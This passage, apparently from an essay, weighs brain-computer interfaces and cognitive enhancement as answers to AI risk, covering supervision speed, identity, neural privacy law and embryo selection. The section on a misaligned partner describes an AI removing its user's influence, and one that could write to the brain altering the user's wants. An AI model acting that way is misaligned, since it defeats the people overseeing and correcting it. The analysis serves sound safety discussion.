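*Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), by the pseudonymous writer niplav, gives the most detailed criticism of merging as a safety measure. One objection is that merging may only speed up interaction. A person at a keyboard can already give an AI feedback, inspect its workings and correct its plans. An implant could let them do these things faster, but if none of them makes an AI safe, doing them faster won't either.

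As niplav accepts, speed can sometimes make a difference in kind. A pilot who can land a plane when the effect of each movement is visible within a tenth of a second will probably crash the same plane if the delay is ten seconds. A faster interface might likewise let someone notice a dangerous plan while the AI is still forming it. A device that writes to the brain might also convey things that no screen can.

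As niplav points out, if an interface makes people twice as fast at supervising an AI, the advantage disappears when the AI becomes twice as fast. Even an interface that made people ten times faster would lose its advantage in about three years and four months if AI speed doubled annually. Those years could still be valuable if they came while researchers were working out how to align superintelligence. The advantage would last only if the interface improved as fast as the AI, and the time people need to make decisions probably limits how much it can improve.

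### The human bottleneck

The same problem affects the work that a merged person and AI could do. Take a task that requires one hour of work by an AI and one hour by a person, who directs and checks the AI. An interface halves the person's time to 0.5 hours. Meanwhile, the AI gets faster:

| AI speed | Person and AI with the interface | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 hours | 0.1 hours |
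| 100 times faster | 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51 hours | 0.01 hours |

The pair takes 6 times as long as the AI alone in the first case and 51 times as long in the second. In general, if the AI becomes s times faster and the person b times faster, the pair takes 1 + s/b times as long as the AI alone. For the pair to take only twice as long as an AI that became 100 times faster, the person would have to do an hour's work in 36 seconds.

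This assumes that an AI working alone can skip the directing and checking. If it also had to do that hour of work, at its own speed, it would need 0.2 or 0.02 hours, still far less than the pair needs.

A slower person can still be useful, because a careful check can be worth the wait. Suppose the fastest AI fails at 5 per cent of its tasks, each failure does damage equal to 100 hours of work, and the person catches four out of five failures. The average total of working time and damage is then 5.01 hours per task for the AI alone and 1.51 hours for the pair. The person remains worth including until the AI's failure rate drops to about 0.6 per cent.

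A company may remove the person sooner than that. If it pays for only a tenth of the damage and other people bear the rest, it saves money by removing the person once failures drop below about 6 per cent. In the example, it would already have removed the person. Making companies pay for all the harm they cause would keep people involved for longer, though not forever if AI keeps improving.

An article in The Conversation about Musk's idea also predicts that the human role will shrink, giving the example of medical decisions too complex for any team of people to follow. The human role has already shrunk in chess, where players used ordinary screens and keyboards.

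Mixed systems do sometimes last. Data centres use ordinary processors alongside specialised AI chips because each is better at certain jobs. Brains might similarly keep a place if they could do something that machines couldn't do more efficiently. Some people suggest that AIs might value experiencing the world as a living creature does, and that a brain might be the easiest way to do so. This is possible, but nobody knows whether an AI would want that experience or how many brains it would need.

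The person could also set only the goals and leave the individual tasks to the AI. This would remove most of the delay, but the person and the AI would still be separate, and the AI could act against the person's interests, just as a manager who runs a shop can steal from its owner.

### What a misaligned partner would do

An AI whose goals conflict with its user's has a reason to remove the user's influence, however fast the link between them. As niplav explains, a person who can change an AI's plans can stop it from fully achieving its goals. This is true for almost any goal, so an AI that pursued one single-mindedly would benefit from removing the person's influence. Merging would then help only if the AI was already aligned.

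The main weakness of the premise that an interface would make people part of the AI is that a fast connection lets a person and an AI exchange information but doesn't give them the same goals. Two rival generals, for example, wouldn't become allies if they could read each other's messages instantly. A person and an AI would likewise remain two parties as long as their interests can conflict.

Musk's comparison with the brain assumes that humans and AI would share goals, which is what he needs to explain. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together in bodies that lived or died as a whole, so natural selection favoured brains in which they cooperated, whereas an AI gets its goals from the company that trains it. As niplav points out, the limbic system is also not a more intelligent rival to the cortex with goals of its own.

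Engineers could try to make the person impossible to remove, for instance by building hardware that works only while it receives signals from a living brain. The AI would then have to keep the person alive, as a cell has to keep its mitochondria. But it wouldn't have to obey the person, and it would gain by controlling the signals. If the interface could write to the brain, the AI might control them by changing what the person wanted.

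A better reply is that an AI might come to share a person's aims if it began as a weak assistant and learned from that person's reactions for twenty years. But this is a hope about how AI systems learn, and it would apply equally to an assistant on a phone. It also depends on the AI staying weak enough for the person to correct it while it learns.

### Writing to the brain

An interface that can write to the brain gives an AI, or anyone who hacks the interface, a new way to manipulate people. Humans have long dealt with liars and have developed some resistance to verbal persuasion. As far as niplav can tell, the brain has no comparable defence against interference with its neurons. Limiting the device to a small area of the brain would not be enough, because brain regions affect one another.

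Urban calls brain hacking the scariest possibility in his essay. A hacker might change how people vote, and they would feel as strongly about the new choice as about any other. Unlike someone who receives a fraudulent email and can show it to a friend, a person with an altered preference may see nothing to report. Urban trusts that a large "brain security" industry would develop, with far more people defending brains than attacking them. This is roughly what happened with computers, but computer owners can restore an infected machine from a backup.

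Today's devices can't do anything like this, because none of them writes ideas to the brain. People could also choose read-only devices. An AI connected to one couldn't alter neurons directly, but it could learn a lot about its user's weaknesses and exploit them through what it showed on a screen.

Long points out, however, that merging also requires writing to the brain, so a read-only device wouldn't be enough. Musk's argument therefore requires interfaces that are less safe than read-only ones. A compromise would be to switch off the writing function regularly and check whether the user still agreed with recent decisions. This would reveal a temporary influence but not a lasting change, and it would be hard for a person who could no longer work without the device.

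After collecting the arguments on both sides, niplav rated research on interfaces about one and a half times as valuable for alignment as before, but still thought other work was more promising. One reason is that researchers who make AI more powerful could use the same interfaces as those who make it safe.

### Whether the person would survive

Merging might also fail the people who chose it, even if it protected humanity as a whole. The philosopher Susan Schneider asks in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019) whether the being that came out of a merger would be the person who went in. In an op-ed that New York Beacon reposted, she explains that this depends on a person's essential properties, the ones they can't lose without ceasing to exist. Giving up such a property knowingly would be "tantamount to suicide". Philosophers disagree about what these properties are:

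| What makes someone the same person over time | If AI is added to an intact brain | If AI parts slowly replace the brain |
|---|---|---|
| The same living brain | The person survives | The person ends at some point |
| Continuing memories and personality | The person survives unless these change too abruptly | The same |
| Nothing, because there is no lasting self | There is no self to lose | The same |

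Many supporters of merging hold a version of the second view, which Schneider calls patternism. If the mind is like a program that runs on the brain, a person could survive as long as the program's pattern continued, whatever it ran on. Ray Kurzweil thinks that because people survive the constant replacement of the particles in their bodies, they could also survive a gradual change to artificial parts.

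*Philosophy professor argues that an implanted tool like Neuralink's* describes how Schneider uses a story by the novelist Greg Egan to test the idea that a matching pattern is enough to make a copy the same person. In the story, doctors implant a chip called "the jewel" in every newborn, and by adulthood it has learned to copy the person's thoughts and behaviour perfectly. Schneider doubts that the jewel could ever be the person, because the brain is still there, thinking alongside it. If doctors then removed the brain, the jewel would say that it felt fine, but it would say that whether or not the person had survived. This is a strong objection to the idea, since two separate things can have the same pattern but can't both be the original person.

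Gradual replacement avoids this problem because there is never a complete second copy. If surgeons replaced 1 per cent of someone's original neurons every month with artificial ones that did exactly the same job, none of the originals would be left after 100 months. The person would have gone to work and recognised their children throughout, without noticing a change. Anyone who thinks that the original person would have died must either name the month in which it happened or accept that people can die gradually. Gradual death is an awkward idea but not an impossible one, since a heap of sand also disappears if someone removes it grain by grain, even though no single grain makes the difference.

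People who want to merge, however, want to become more intelligent, so they don't want parts that do exactly the same job. If each month's change left 98 per cent of the person's character and ways of thinking as they were, only about 13 per cent would remain after 100 months. Each version of the person would closely resemble the one before, but the last would have little in common with the first. On most continuity views the person would survive, much as a woman of fifty is the same person as the girl of five she once was. But someone who merges to preserve what they are now might not think this kind of survival worth having.

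Adding AI and leaving the brain alone seems safer, but the brain's share of the thinking may still shrink. If the brain and the AI began by doing equal amounts and the AI's capacity doubled every year, the brain would do about a thousandth of the thinking after ten years. The person would still be alive on any of these views that allow for persons, but might have no more say in what the combined agent did than a shareholder with 0.1 per cent of the votes.

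### Otto's notebook and an assistant that learns

Clark and Chalmers's extended mind thesis offers a more hopeful account of adding AI. In their 1998 paper, Inga remembers the address of a museum and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the same address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was there before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because his notebook serves the same function as her memory. If they are right, minds already extend beyond the brain, and an AI could become part of someone's mind without replacing any of it. Urban shares this intuition. In a passage quoted in organism.earth's *Tim Urban*, he writes that a cyborg's capabilities matter, "not from which side of the skull" they come.

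Clark and Chalmers count something a person consults as part of that person's mind only under certain conditions. In their example, Otto always has his notebook with him, can easily use it, and trusts what it says without checking. He also wrote the entries himself, so he accepted them when he wrote them. An AI assistant could be just as available and easy to use, but it produces new claims that its user has never considered. This makes it more like a notebook to which someone else keeps adding pages. Automatic trust helps make the notebook part of Otto's mind, but it would also let that other person put beliefs into his mind.

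The thesis is also about where a mind is, not what keeps someone the same person. If Otto lost his notebook, he would lose some of his memory but still be the same person.

### Devices that someone else controls

In 2010, Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, received an implant that recorded her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was likely. She became much more confident and came to feel that she and the device were one. Then its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money. She and her husband tried to buy the device, but she had to have it removed, and she grieved for it.

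Leggett's implant wrote nothing to her brain and sent her only simple warnings, yet her sense of who she was changed. This counts against Musk's view that the speed of a connection determines how closely it joins a person to a machine. Her experience also complicates Schneider's warning, because the threat to her identity came when she lost the device. *Embrace the Fusion with Neural Technology* reports that people who use such devices say the devices restore or preserve parts of their identity.

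An implant can also fail its user while still in the body. When the company Second Sight got into financial trouble, it stopped supporting the artificial retinas it had sold, and the more than 350 people who had them could no longer count on repairs.

A company that runs an AI partner could change it as well as withdraw it. If an update made Otto's notebook recommend a different museum, and the notebook was part of his mind, the company would have changed his mind without asking him. If the notebook was not part of his mind, he and the notebook were never one agent. In either case, the company has power over Otto, so merging moves the possible conflict from the AI to the company rather than removing it.

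Dependence on an implant gives its maker more power over the user. If an implant raised someone's income by 30,000 a year, its maker could charge up to 30,000 a year before the user would be better off without it. Ten years later, the user might have forgotten how to work unaided, so that losing the implant would cost 60,000 a year. The maker could then double the fee without having improved anything. Users would be safer if they owned their devices, could run the software themselves and could refuse updates. But a device that never received updates would fall behind the AI systems that users had merged to keep up with.

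### Coercion and mental privacy

People may have to accept implants that they don't want. In a fictional op-ed set in the future, which GotchaMobi's *Should You Merge With A.I.?* reposted, Schneider describes professionals who add chips to their brains because AI is causing mass unemployment, though nobody forces them to. In a hypothetical law firm, an implant costs 10,000 and wins its owner 30,000 of business from colleagues without one, so every lawyer has a reason to get it. If they all do and the firm attracts no new clients, each ends up 10,000 poorer, but any lawyer who refuses loses even more.

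A dictatorship that could read attitudes from the brain might identify opponents before they said or did anything, and one that could also write to the brain might punish disloyal thoughts or prevent them. Such a regime could be very hard to overthrow. Current technology is far from this, partly because decoders need the person's cooperation. In 2023, researchers at the University of Texas used a brain scanner to recover the gist of stories that people were hearing. Each participant first had to spend 16 hours in the scanner to train the decoder, a decoder trained on one person didn't work on another, and people could defeat it by thinking about something else. A government could force someone into a scanner, but forcing them to concentrate would be harder. This protection would be weaker for someone who had worn a device for years and trained it willingly.

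Ordinary use could also expose private thoughts. In one of Bashkansky's scenes from 2027, she is making coffee and briefly thinks of someone she will meet for lunch the next day. Her headband passes this thought to an AI agent, which starts preparing material for the conversation. Bashkansky presents this as a convenience, but if she had been thinking about leaving her job and her employer owned the account, the same feature would have revealed this to her employer.

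The first legal protections mostly concern data:

- Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator through a headset he had bought.
- Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024. Colorado's definition covers data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify someone. California's leaves out anything a company infers from other sources, such as a person's typing.
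- The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal or manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Its introductory text mentions interfaces between machines and brains.
- UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025, which is not legally binding.

The European ban comes closest to dealing with write access, though it would be hard to enforce if victims couldn't tell that anyone had influenced them. Privacy laws rely heavily on consent, which means less when someone could lose their job for refusing. None of these rules clearly gives a person like Leggett the right to keep an implant, or gives Otto the right to refuse an update.

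### Merged and unmerged people

If only some people merged, they might become the "sinister elite" that one of Vinge's reviewers warned about. Musk says everyone who wants an interface should have one, so that billions of merged people make decisions together. He told Axios that he wanted to democratise intelligence and prevent a monopoly. But implants require surgeons and money, and the first buyers might gain a lead that later buyers could never make up. If incomes followed productivity, and a tenth of the population merged and became five times as productive as everyone else, that tenth would receive about 36 per cent of all income. If they became 20 times as productive, they would receive about 69 per cent. Unmerged people would then have to bid against them for land and housing.

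People who merge with AI might treat unmerged people better than a separate AI would, because they would have unmerged parents and friends and would remember being unmerged themselves. This protection would weaken as the AI did more of their thinking, and later generations might have no such memories.

Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even Altman's best case would mean the extinction of our species. Altman does write of designing "our own descendants", and says that people might otherwise fade away after serving as a "biological bootloader" for digital minds. Whether a successful merge would amount to extinction depends partly on whether merged people still count as human, but more on whether anyone could safely refuse. If people could live well unmerged for as long as they liked, humanity would have gained a new branch without losing anything. But if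 they had to merge or starve, few unmerged people would remain after several generations, and those who merged wouldn't have chosen to freely.

Altman has since described more modest aims. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people" (The Nation, 2026). Dean Ball, by contrast, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* that it is hard to imagine people keeping their grasp on the world without an accelerated fusion of human and machine.

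In the bottleneck example, the pair falls behind because s/b grows. People could keep that ratio down either by increasing their own speed or by limiting the speed of AI. Bashkansky allows for a limit when she writes that society may choose to pace itself. Limiting AI would require cooperation between companies and states. Altman called for worldwide coordination in 2017, though he thought AI progress probably couldn't be stopped. If a limit worked, it would also protect people who never wanted an implant, which a faster interface wouldn't do.

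## Cognitive enhancement of humans

People could try to improve their own brains instead of connecting them to an AI system. Most forms of cognitive enhancement involve no AI partner whose goals could conflict with the user's. Supporters claim that enhanced people could keep pace with AI, so that it would not outcompete them, and that they would make better decisions about AI, such as how to align it or whether to build it at all. Keeping pace would require human ability to keep growing for as long as AI's does, while better judgement would only have to arrive before people make a decision they can't reverse.

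### Drugs, stimulation and memory implants

Researchers often express gains in IQ points. The average IQ is 100, and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread, is 15.

Stimulant drugs change the levels of chemical messengers in the brain. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Carl Roberts and colleagues found that the stimulants modafinil and methylphenidate raised healthy adults' test performance by between a tenth and a quarter of a standard deviation, which is roughly like gaining 2 or 3 IQ points for a few hours.

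Brain stimulation uses magnetic pulses or weak currents to make neurons more or less likely to fire. In healthy adults, its effects on cognition have been small and inconsistent. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on ways to increase human intelligence, doubts that magnetic stimulation would raise the limit of anyone's insight, but thinks it might remove inhibitions that keep people below that limit (*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, 2024). He gives no data for this.

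Memory implants have produced larger effects, but only in patients. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded the brain activity of people with epilepsy as they memorised images, then used electrodes to replay the patterns associated with successful recall. Memory performance improved by about 35 per cent. Many people with epilepsy have poor memories, so a healthy person might gain much less, and a better memory would not necessarily improve reasoning.

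Methods that change the brain's genes or cells might do more, but they would take longer. The figures for gene editing in this table are Benson-Tilsen's guesses:

| Method | How it works | Gain | Delay before it helps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Change chemical signals | 2 or 3 points, for hours | None | Side effects, lost sleep |
| Brain stimulation | Changes how readily neurons fire | Small, inconsistent | None for simple devices | Rare seizures |
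| Memory implant | Replays activity linked to good recall | About a third better memory in patients | Years of trials | Brain surgery |
| Embryo selection | Parents choose the embryo with the best genetic score | About 2.5 to 6 points | About 20 years | Unwanted traits linked to the score |
| Gene editing before birth | Changes many genetic variants at once | Perhaps 50 points | Development, then about 20 years | Errors that the child passes on |
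| Gene editing in adults | Delivers edits to brain cells | 30 to 45 points at the very most | Unknown, perhaps decades | Damaged DNA |
| Brain organoids | Add brain tissue grown from stem cells | Nobody has measured it | Unknown, perhaps decades | Faulty wiring, a changed sense of self |

### How much embryo selection could add

A couple having in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually has several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up the small effects of many genetic variants to get a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as height or IQ. The couple then has the embryo with the highest score implanted.

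The average gain depends on how much the embryos' scores differ and how many embryos there are. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, assume that the variance of the scores among siblings is half the variance in the population. If a score accounts for a share r² of the variance in IQ, the standard deviation of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos is then:

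15 × r / √2

The score Karavani and colleagues used accounted for 4.3 per cent of the variance, so r is about 0.21 and the embryos' predictions have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The best of five random draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. Multiplying these by 2.2 points gives gains of about 2.6 and 3.4 points. Their simulations gave about 2.5 and 3.

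The same calculation shows what better scores or more embryos would achieve:

| Embryos | Score accounts for 4.3% | 14% | 33% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 18.8 |

A score four times as accurate doubles the gain from embryo selection, but increasing the number of embryos from ten to 100 raises it by only about 60 per cent. A typical IVF cycle yields about five viable embryos, and fewer for older mothers.

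Estimates of the IQ gain from embryo selection have fallen as geneticists learned more about polygenic scores. Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* that choosing among ten embryos could add at most about 11.5 points, assuming a score could capture half the variance in IQ. They expected the effects of selection alone to be significant but probably not drastic over the next 50 years. A few years later, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gave an upper limit of 9 points. The geneticist Sasha Gusev puts the limit at about 6 in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*.

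Gusev's limit is lower because a score can predict IQ across a population for reasons that don't help parents choose between embryos. The score may partly reflect ancestry, or the home that the parents' genes lead them to provide, and siblings share both. A study of siblings suggested that common genetic variants account for only 14 per cent of the variance in IQ once these influences are removed, and existing scores account for 4.9 per cent. The limit could be higher if researchers used better intelligence tests or included rare variants, which current scores miss.

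A gain of 6 points is smaller than the typical difference of 8 points between one person's results on the same test taken 30 days apart. The gain is also only an average. In one of Karavani and colleagues' examples, average parents choose the best of ten embryos using a much better score. Their child would have an expected IQ of 106, with a 95 per cent chance of an IQ between 88 and 125, and about one such child in four would be below average.

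Nobody has yet measured the adult IQ of people whose parents selected them this way. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls screening with polygenic scores experimental and says that most of the data come from models. The newest evidence, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (September 2026), is about breast cancer. It found that the embryos' risk scores usually differed only modestly, and did not support using the scores alone in everyday care. Selecting for IQ could also select for other traits. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by the group behind the 2019 study, notes that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ is correlated with the risks of anorexia and autism.

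### Stronger genetic methods

*Iterated embryo selection* describes a way to repeat the process without waiting for children to grow up. A laboratory would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos and select again. Five rounds at 6 points each would add up to 30 points, but the actual gain would be somewhat smaller because selection reduces genetic variation. The main obstacle is producing working eggs and sperm from stem cells.

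Benson-Tilsen thinks that repeated selection or editing many variants could add 50 IQ points. He assumes that a laboratory could raise the genetic score by 10 standard deviations and a third of this would show up as intelligence. With Gusev's figure of 4.9 per cent, the same calculation gives about 33 points. Both estimates rest on the assumption that the effects of variants keep adding up far beyond anything geneticists have observed in living people.

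There is also a general reason for caution, which Benson-Tilsen calls Algernon's law. If a simple change to the brain made people more intelligent without any drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already. But some of the drawbacks may no longer matter. A brain that needed more energy would have been a serious disadvantage in a famine, but is barely a disadvantage in a country with plenty of food.

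Editing genes in adults' brains would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. But the edits would miss many cells, and the relevant genes have much of their effect during childhood.

### Kitamura's comparison of interfaces and organoids

In principle, brain tissue outside the skull could grow without the limits on a natural brain. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares adding such tissue, adding a machine through a brain interface, and doing both. The criteria are how much information the enhanced person can process, the risk to their identity, and whether they can still give authentic consent, meaning that their decisions remain their own.

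| | Processing capacity | Identity risk | Capacity for authentic consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural brain | Limited | None | Limited |
| Interface | Unlimited | None | Limited |
| Organoid | Unlimited | Uncontrolled | Unlimited |
| Both | Unlimited | Controlled | Unlimited |

This result follows mostly from Kitamura's assumptions that a larger organoid brings a larger identity risk and that the user's own brain must do whatever processing makes consent valid. A person with an interface can therefore consent only as fast as their brain can follow the machine, however powerful the machine is. An organoid raises that limit because Kitamura counts it as part of the brain. Combining an organoid with a machine requires less new tissue for the same capacity. For example, to go from a capacity of 100 to 300, someone could add 200 units of organoid, or 100 of organoid and 100 of machine.

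Kitamura then supposes that AI grows exponentially and that people adopt only as much enhancement as they need to compete with it. At first they need none. Once AI overtakes the natural brain, any of the three methods is enough. Later, interfaces reach the limit on consent, and only people with organoids can keep up.

Nobody has tested any of this. The model puts the identity risk of interfaces at zero only because its formula counts nothing except organoid tissue. Rita Leggett's grief over losing her seizure-warning implant suggests that the real risk isn't zero. "Controlled" is also too favourable a description of the combined method. If AI capacity started at the human level and doubled every year, a person would need 1,024 times a natural brain's capacity to keep up after ten years. Even if machines supplied 90 per cent of this, the rest would take about 100 brains' worth of new tissue.

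Kitamura acknowledges that the model ignores how fast the technology could develop. Human organoids have connected to some extent with mouse brains. But a reader of the *Overview* who researched enhancement for several years warns that it is very hard to wire new neurons correctly into an adult brain, and that misconnected neurons do more harm than missing ones.

### Whether enhanced people could keep pace

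Even a gain of 50 points would soon stop being enough if AI continued to improve, as would a faster interface. Suppose that enhancement doubled people's abilities every generation, or 25 years, while AI's abilities doubled every year. After one generation, people would be twice as capable and AI about 34 million times as capable. Enhancement would therefore let people keep up only if something also limited AI.

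The case for using enhancement to improve judgement is stronger, because good judgement may depend on a few exceptional people, and a small rise in average intelligence greatly increases their number. Among a million people with an average IQ of 100, about 1,350 score above 145. If the average were 106 and the spread stayed the same, about 4,700 would. If solving the alignment problem requires a rare kind of ability, even ordinary embryo selection could make a solution more likely.

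### Whether they would arrive in time

A child from an embryo that parents chose in October 2026 would turn 20 in 2047. Forecasts of AGI fall on both sides of that date. In July 2026, Metaculus, which combines many people's predictions, showed a forecast of October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives median dates of 2050 for its experts and 2047 for people with strong forecasting records, using a demanding definition of AGI and assuming that it arrives before 2100. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The child would be 5 on the Metaculus date and about 23 on the experts' median date.

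Stronger methods would take longer. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen estimates that $200 million to $1 billion could make a strong genetic method technically possible within 5 or 10 years. Children born using the method would then have to grow up. A reader guesses that enhancement of even 20 to 30 points is about 50 years away, because researchers would want to see one cautiously modified generation reach adulthood before trying more.

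The chance that superintelligence has not yet arrived after each of these delays depends on how likely it is to arrive each year:

| Yearly chance that superintelligence arrives | Not here after 20 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 55% | 36% |
| 5% | 36% | 21% | 8% |
| 10% | 12% | 4% | 0.5% |

At a 5 per cent yearly chance, shortening a 30-year wait by five years would raise the chance of being in time from 21 to 28 per cent. Cutting the yearly chance from 10 to 2 per cent would help far more, raising the chance of being in time from 4 to 55 per cent. This explains why Yudkowsky, according to Benson-Tilsen, recommends combining enhancement with a delay in building AGI. A treaty would give enhanced people time to grow up, and they might find a lasting solution before the treaty failed.

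AI could also shorten the wait by speeding up research on enhancement. But an AI able to solve the hardest problems in stem cell biology might already be capable enough to be dangerous.

### The case for enhancing people first

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen sets out the argument that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would reduce the risk of human extinction. Part of the argument is the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's reversal test. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would make it safer from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest one, so a higher level is probably safer.

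He also argues that achieving good outcomes takes more understanding than causing bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Developers can make AI more capable through trial and error, whereas a failed attempt to align a superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it. Extra intelligence should therefore help most with problems that people have to solve by thinking before they act.

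Enhancement might also weaken the reasons for building AGI. Benson-Tilsen argues that if many brilliant people were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to risk building AGI to do it. This effect is probably small, because companies would still want AI workers that run around the clock and can be copied in seconds.

He also hopes that more intelligent AI researchers would see the danger and stop, and that others would find their warnings hard to dismiss. But seeing the danger isn't enough to make people stop when their rivals continue. Elon Musk, for example, warned about AI for years and then founded a company to build it.

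### Faster AI research and the question of wisdom

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen collects the arguments against his own position. The most serious is that enhanced people might speed up AI development more than they speed up safety. Suppose developers need 20 years to build superintelligence and researchers need 30 to learn how to align it. If enhancement made both groups twice as fast, they would need 10 and 15 years. Superintelligence would still come first, and ten years sooner. Enhancement would change the order only if it sped up alignment much more, for instance fourfold, to 7.5 years.

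Cognitive enhancement may instead speed up AI development more than alignment research or regulation. AI developers can run many experiments at once and combine new ideas, so they can make use of a large number of fairly bright people. Alignment researchers have fewer experiments to learn from and may depend more on a few outstanding thinkers. Regulation depends less on new ideas than on persuading politicians and negotiating agreements, which enhanced scientists would hardly speed up. Embryo selection is therefore badly suited to helping alignment or regulation, since it would mostly produce people slightly more intelligent than they would otherwise have been. Stronger genetic methods would be better suited but are further away.

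Benson-Tilsen replies that if intelligent people reliably build dangerous technology, society is directing them badly, and that correcting this is a hard problem that needs more intelligence. The reply gives a good reason to want that problem solved, but it doesn't show that enhanced people would solve it before they did harm.

Another objection is that intelligence isn't wisdom. Benson-Tilsen compares enhancement to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult without an adult's self-control. A reader adds that millions of people may already have IQs above 145, and that almost none of them work on the risks of AI. Estimates of their number in the discussion range from about 1 million to 11 million. Embryo selection would add about 3,300 more per million births, so it would change little unless those people chose their work differently.

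In reply, Benson-Tilsen argues that judgement is a difficult mental task, so more intelligence should improve it. He also suggests that parents and schools could help enhanced children develop other qualities. But IQ is much easier to measure than wisdom, and parents can select only for traits that a laboratory can score. The reversal test is also weak here, because present laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, and a sudden change could do damage even if higher intelligence would be better in the long run.

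### Unequal access

Enhancement could also make humans compete more with one another. A reader of the *Overview* expects only a small fraction of the world's population to be enhanced, leaving everyone else further behind. IVF is expensive, and even if it were free, families without European ancestry would gain less because polygenic scores are considerably less accurate for them.

The advantage from genetic methods could build up over generations. If a tenth of families gained 6 IQ points in each of three generations and married only one another, their descendants could be up to 18 points ahead, which is more than one standard deviation. Whether other people would be worse off depends on how the descendants used their advantage. If they discovered a cure for a disease, everyone could benefit, but if they took places at leading universities or seats in government, fewer would be left for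 others.

Governments might also compete. If a state enhanced its citizens and refused to share the technology, a rival might rush to build AGI to avoid falling behind, which would hasten the danger that enhancement was meant to prevent.

Benson-Tilsen argues that enhancement should be open to everyone. He thinks that restricting it to people of good character would be unworkable and ethically fraught, and that wide access would strengthen the majority who don't want anyone to build AGI against the few who do. Public funding could bring universal access closer, as it has for vaccines. But enhancement would be expensive at first, and children born with it in those years would already be adults, working and voting, when the first children born under universal access started school.
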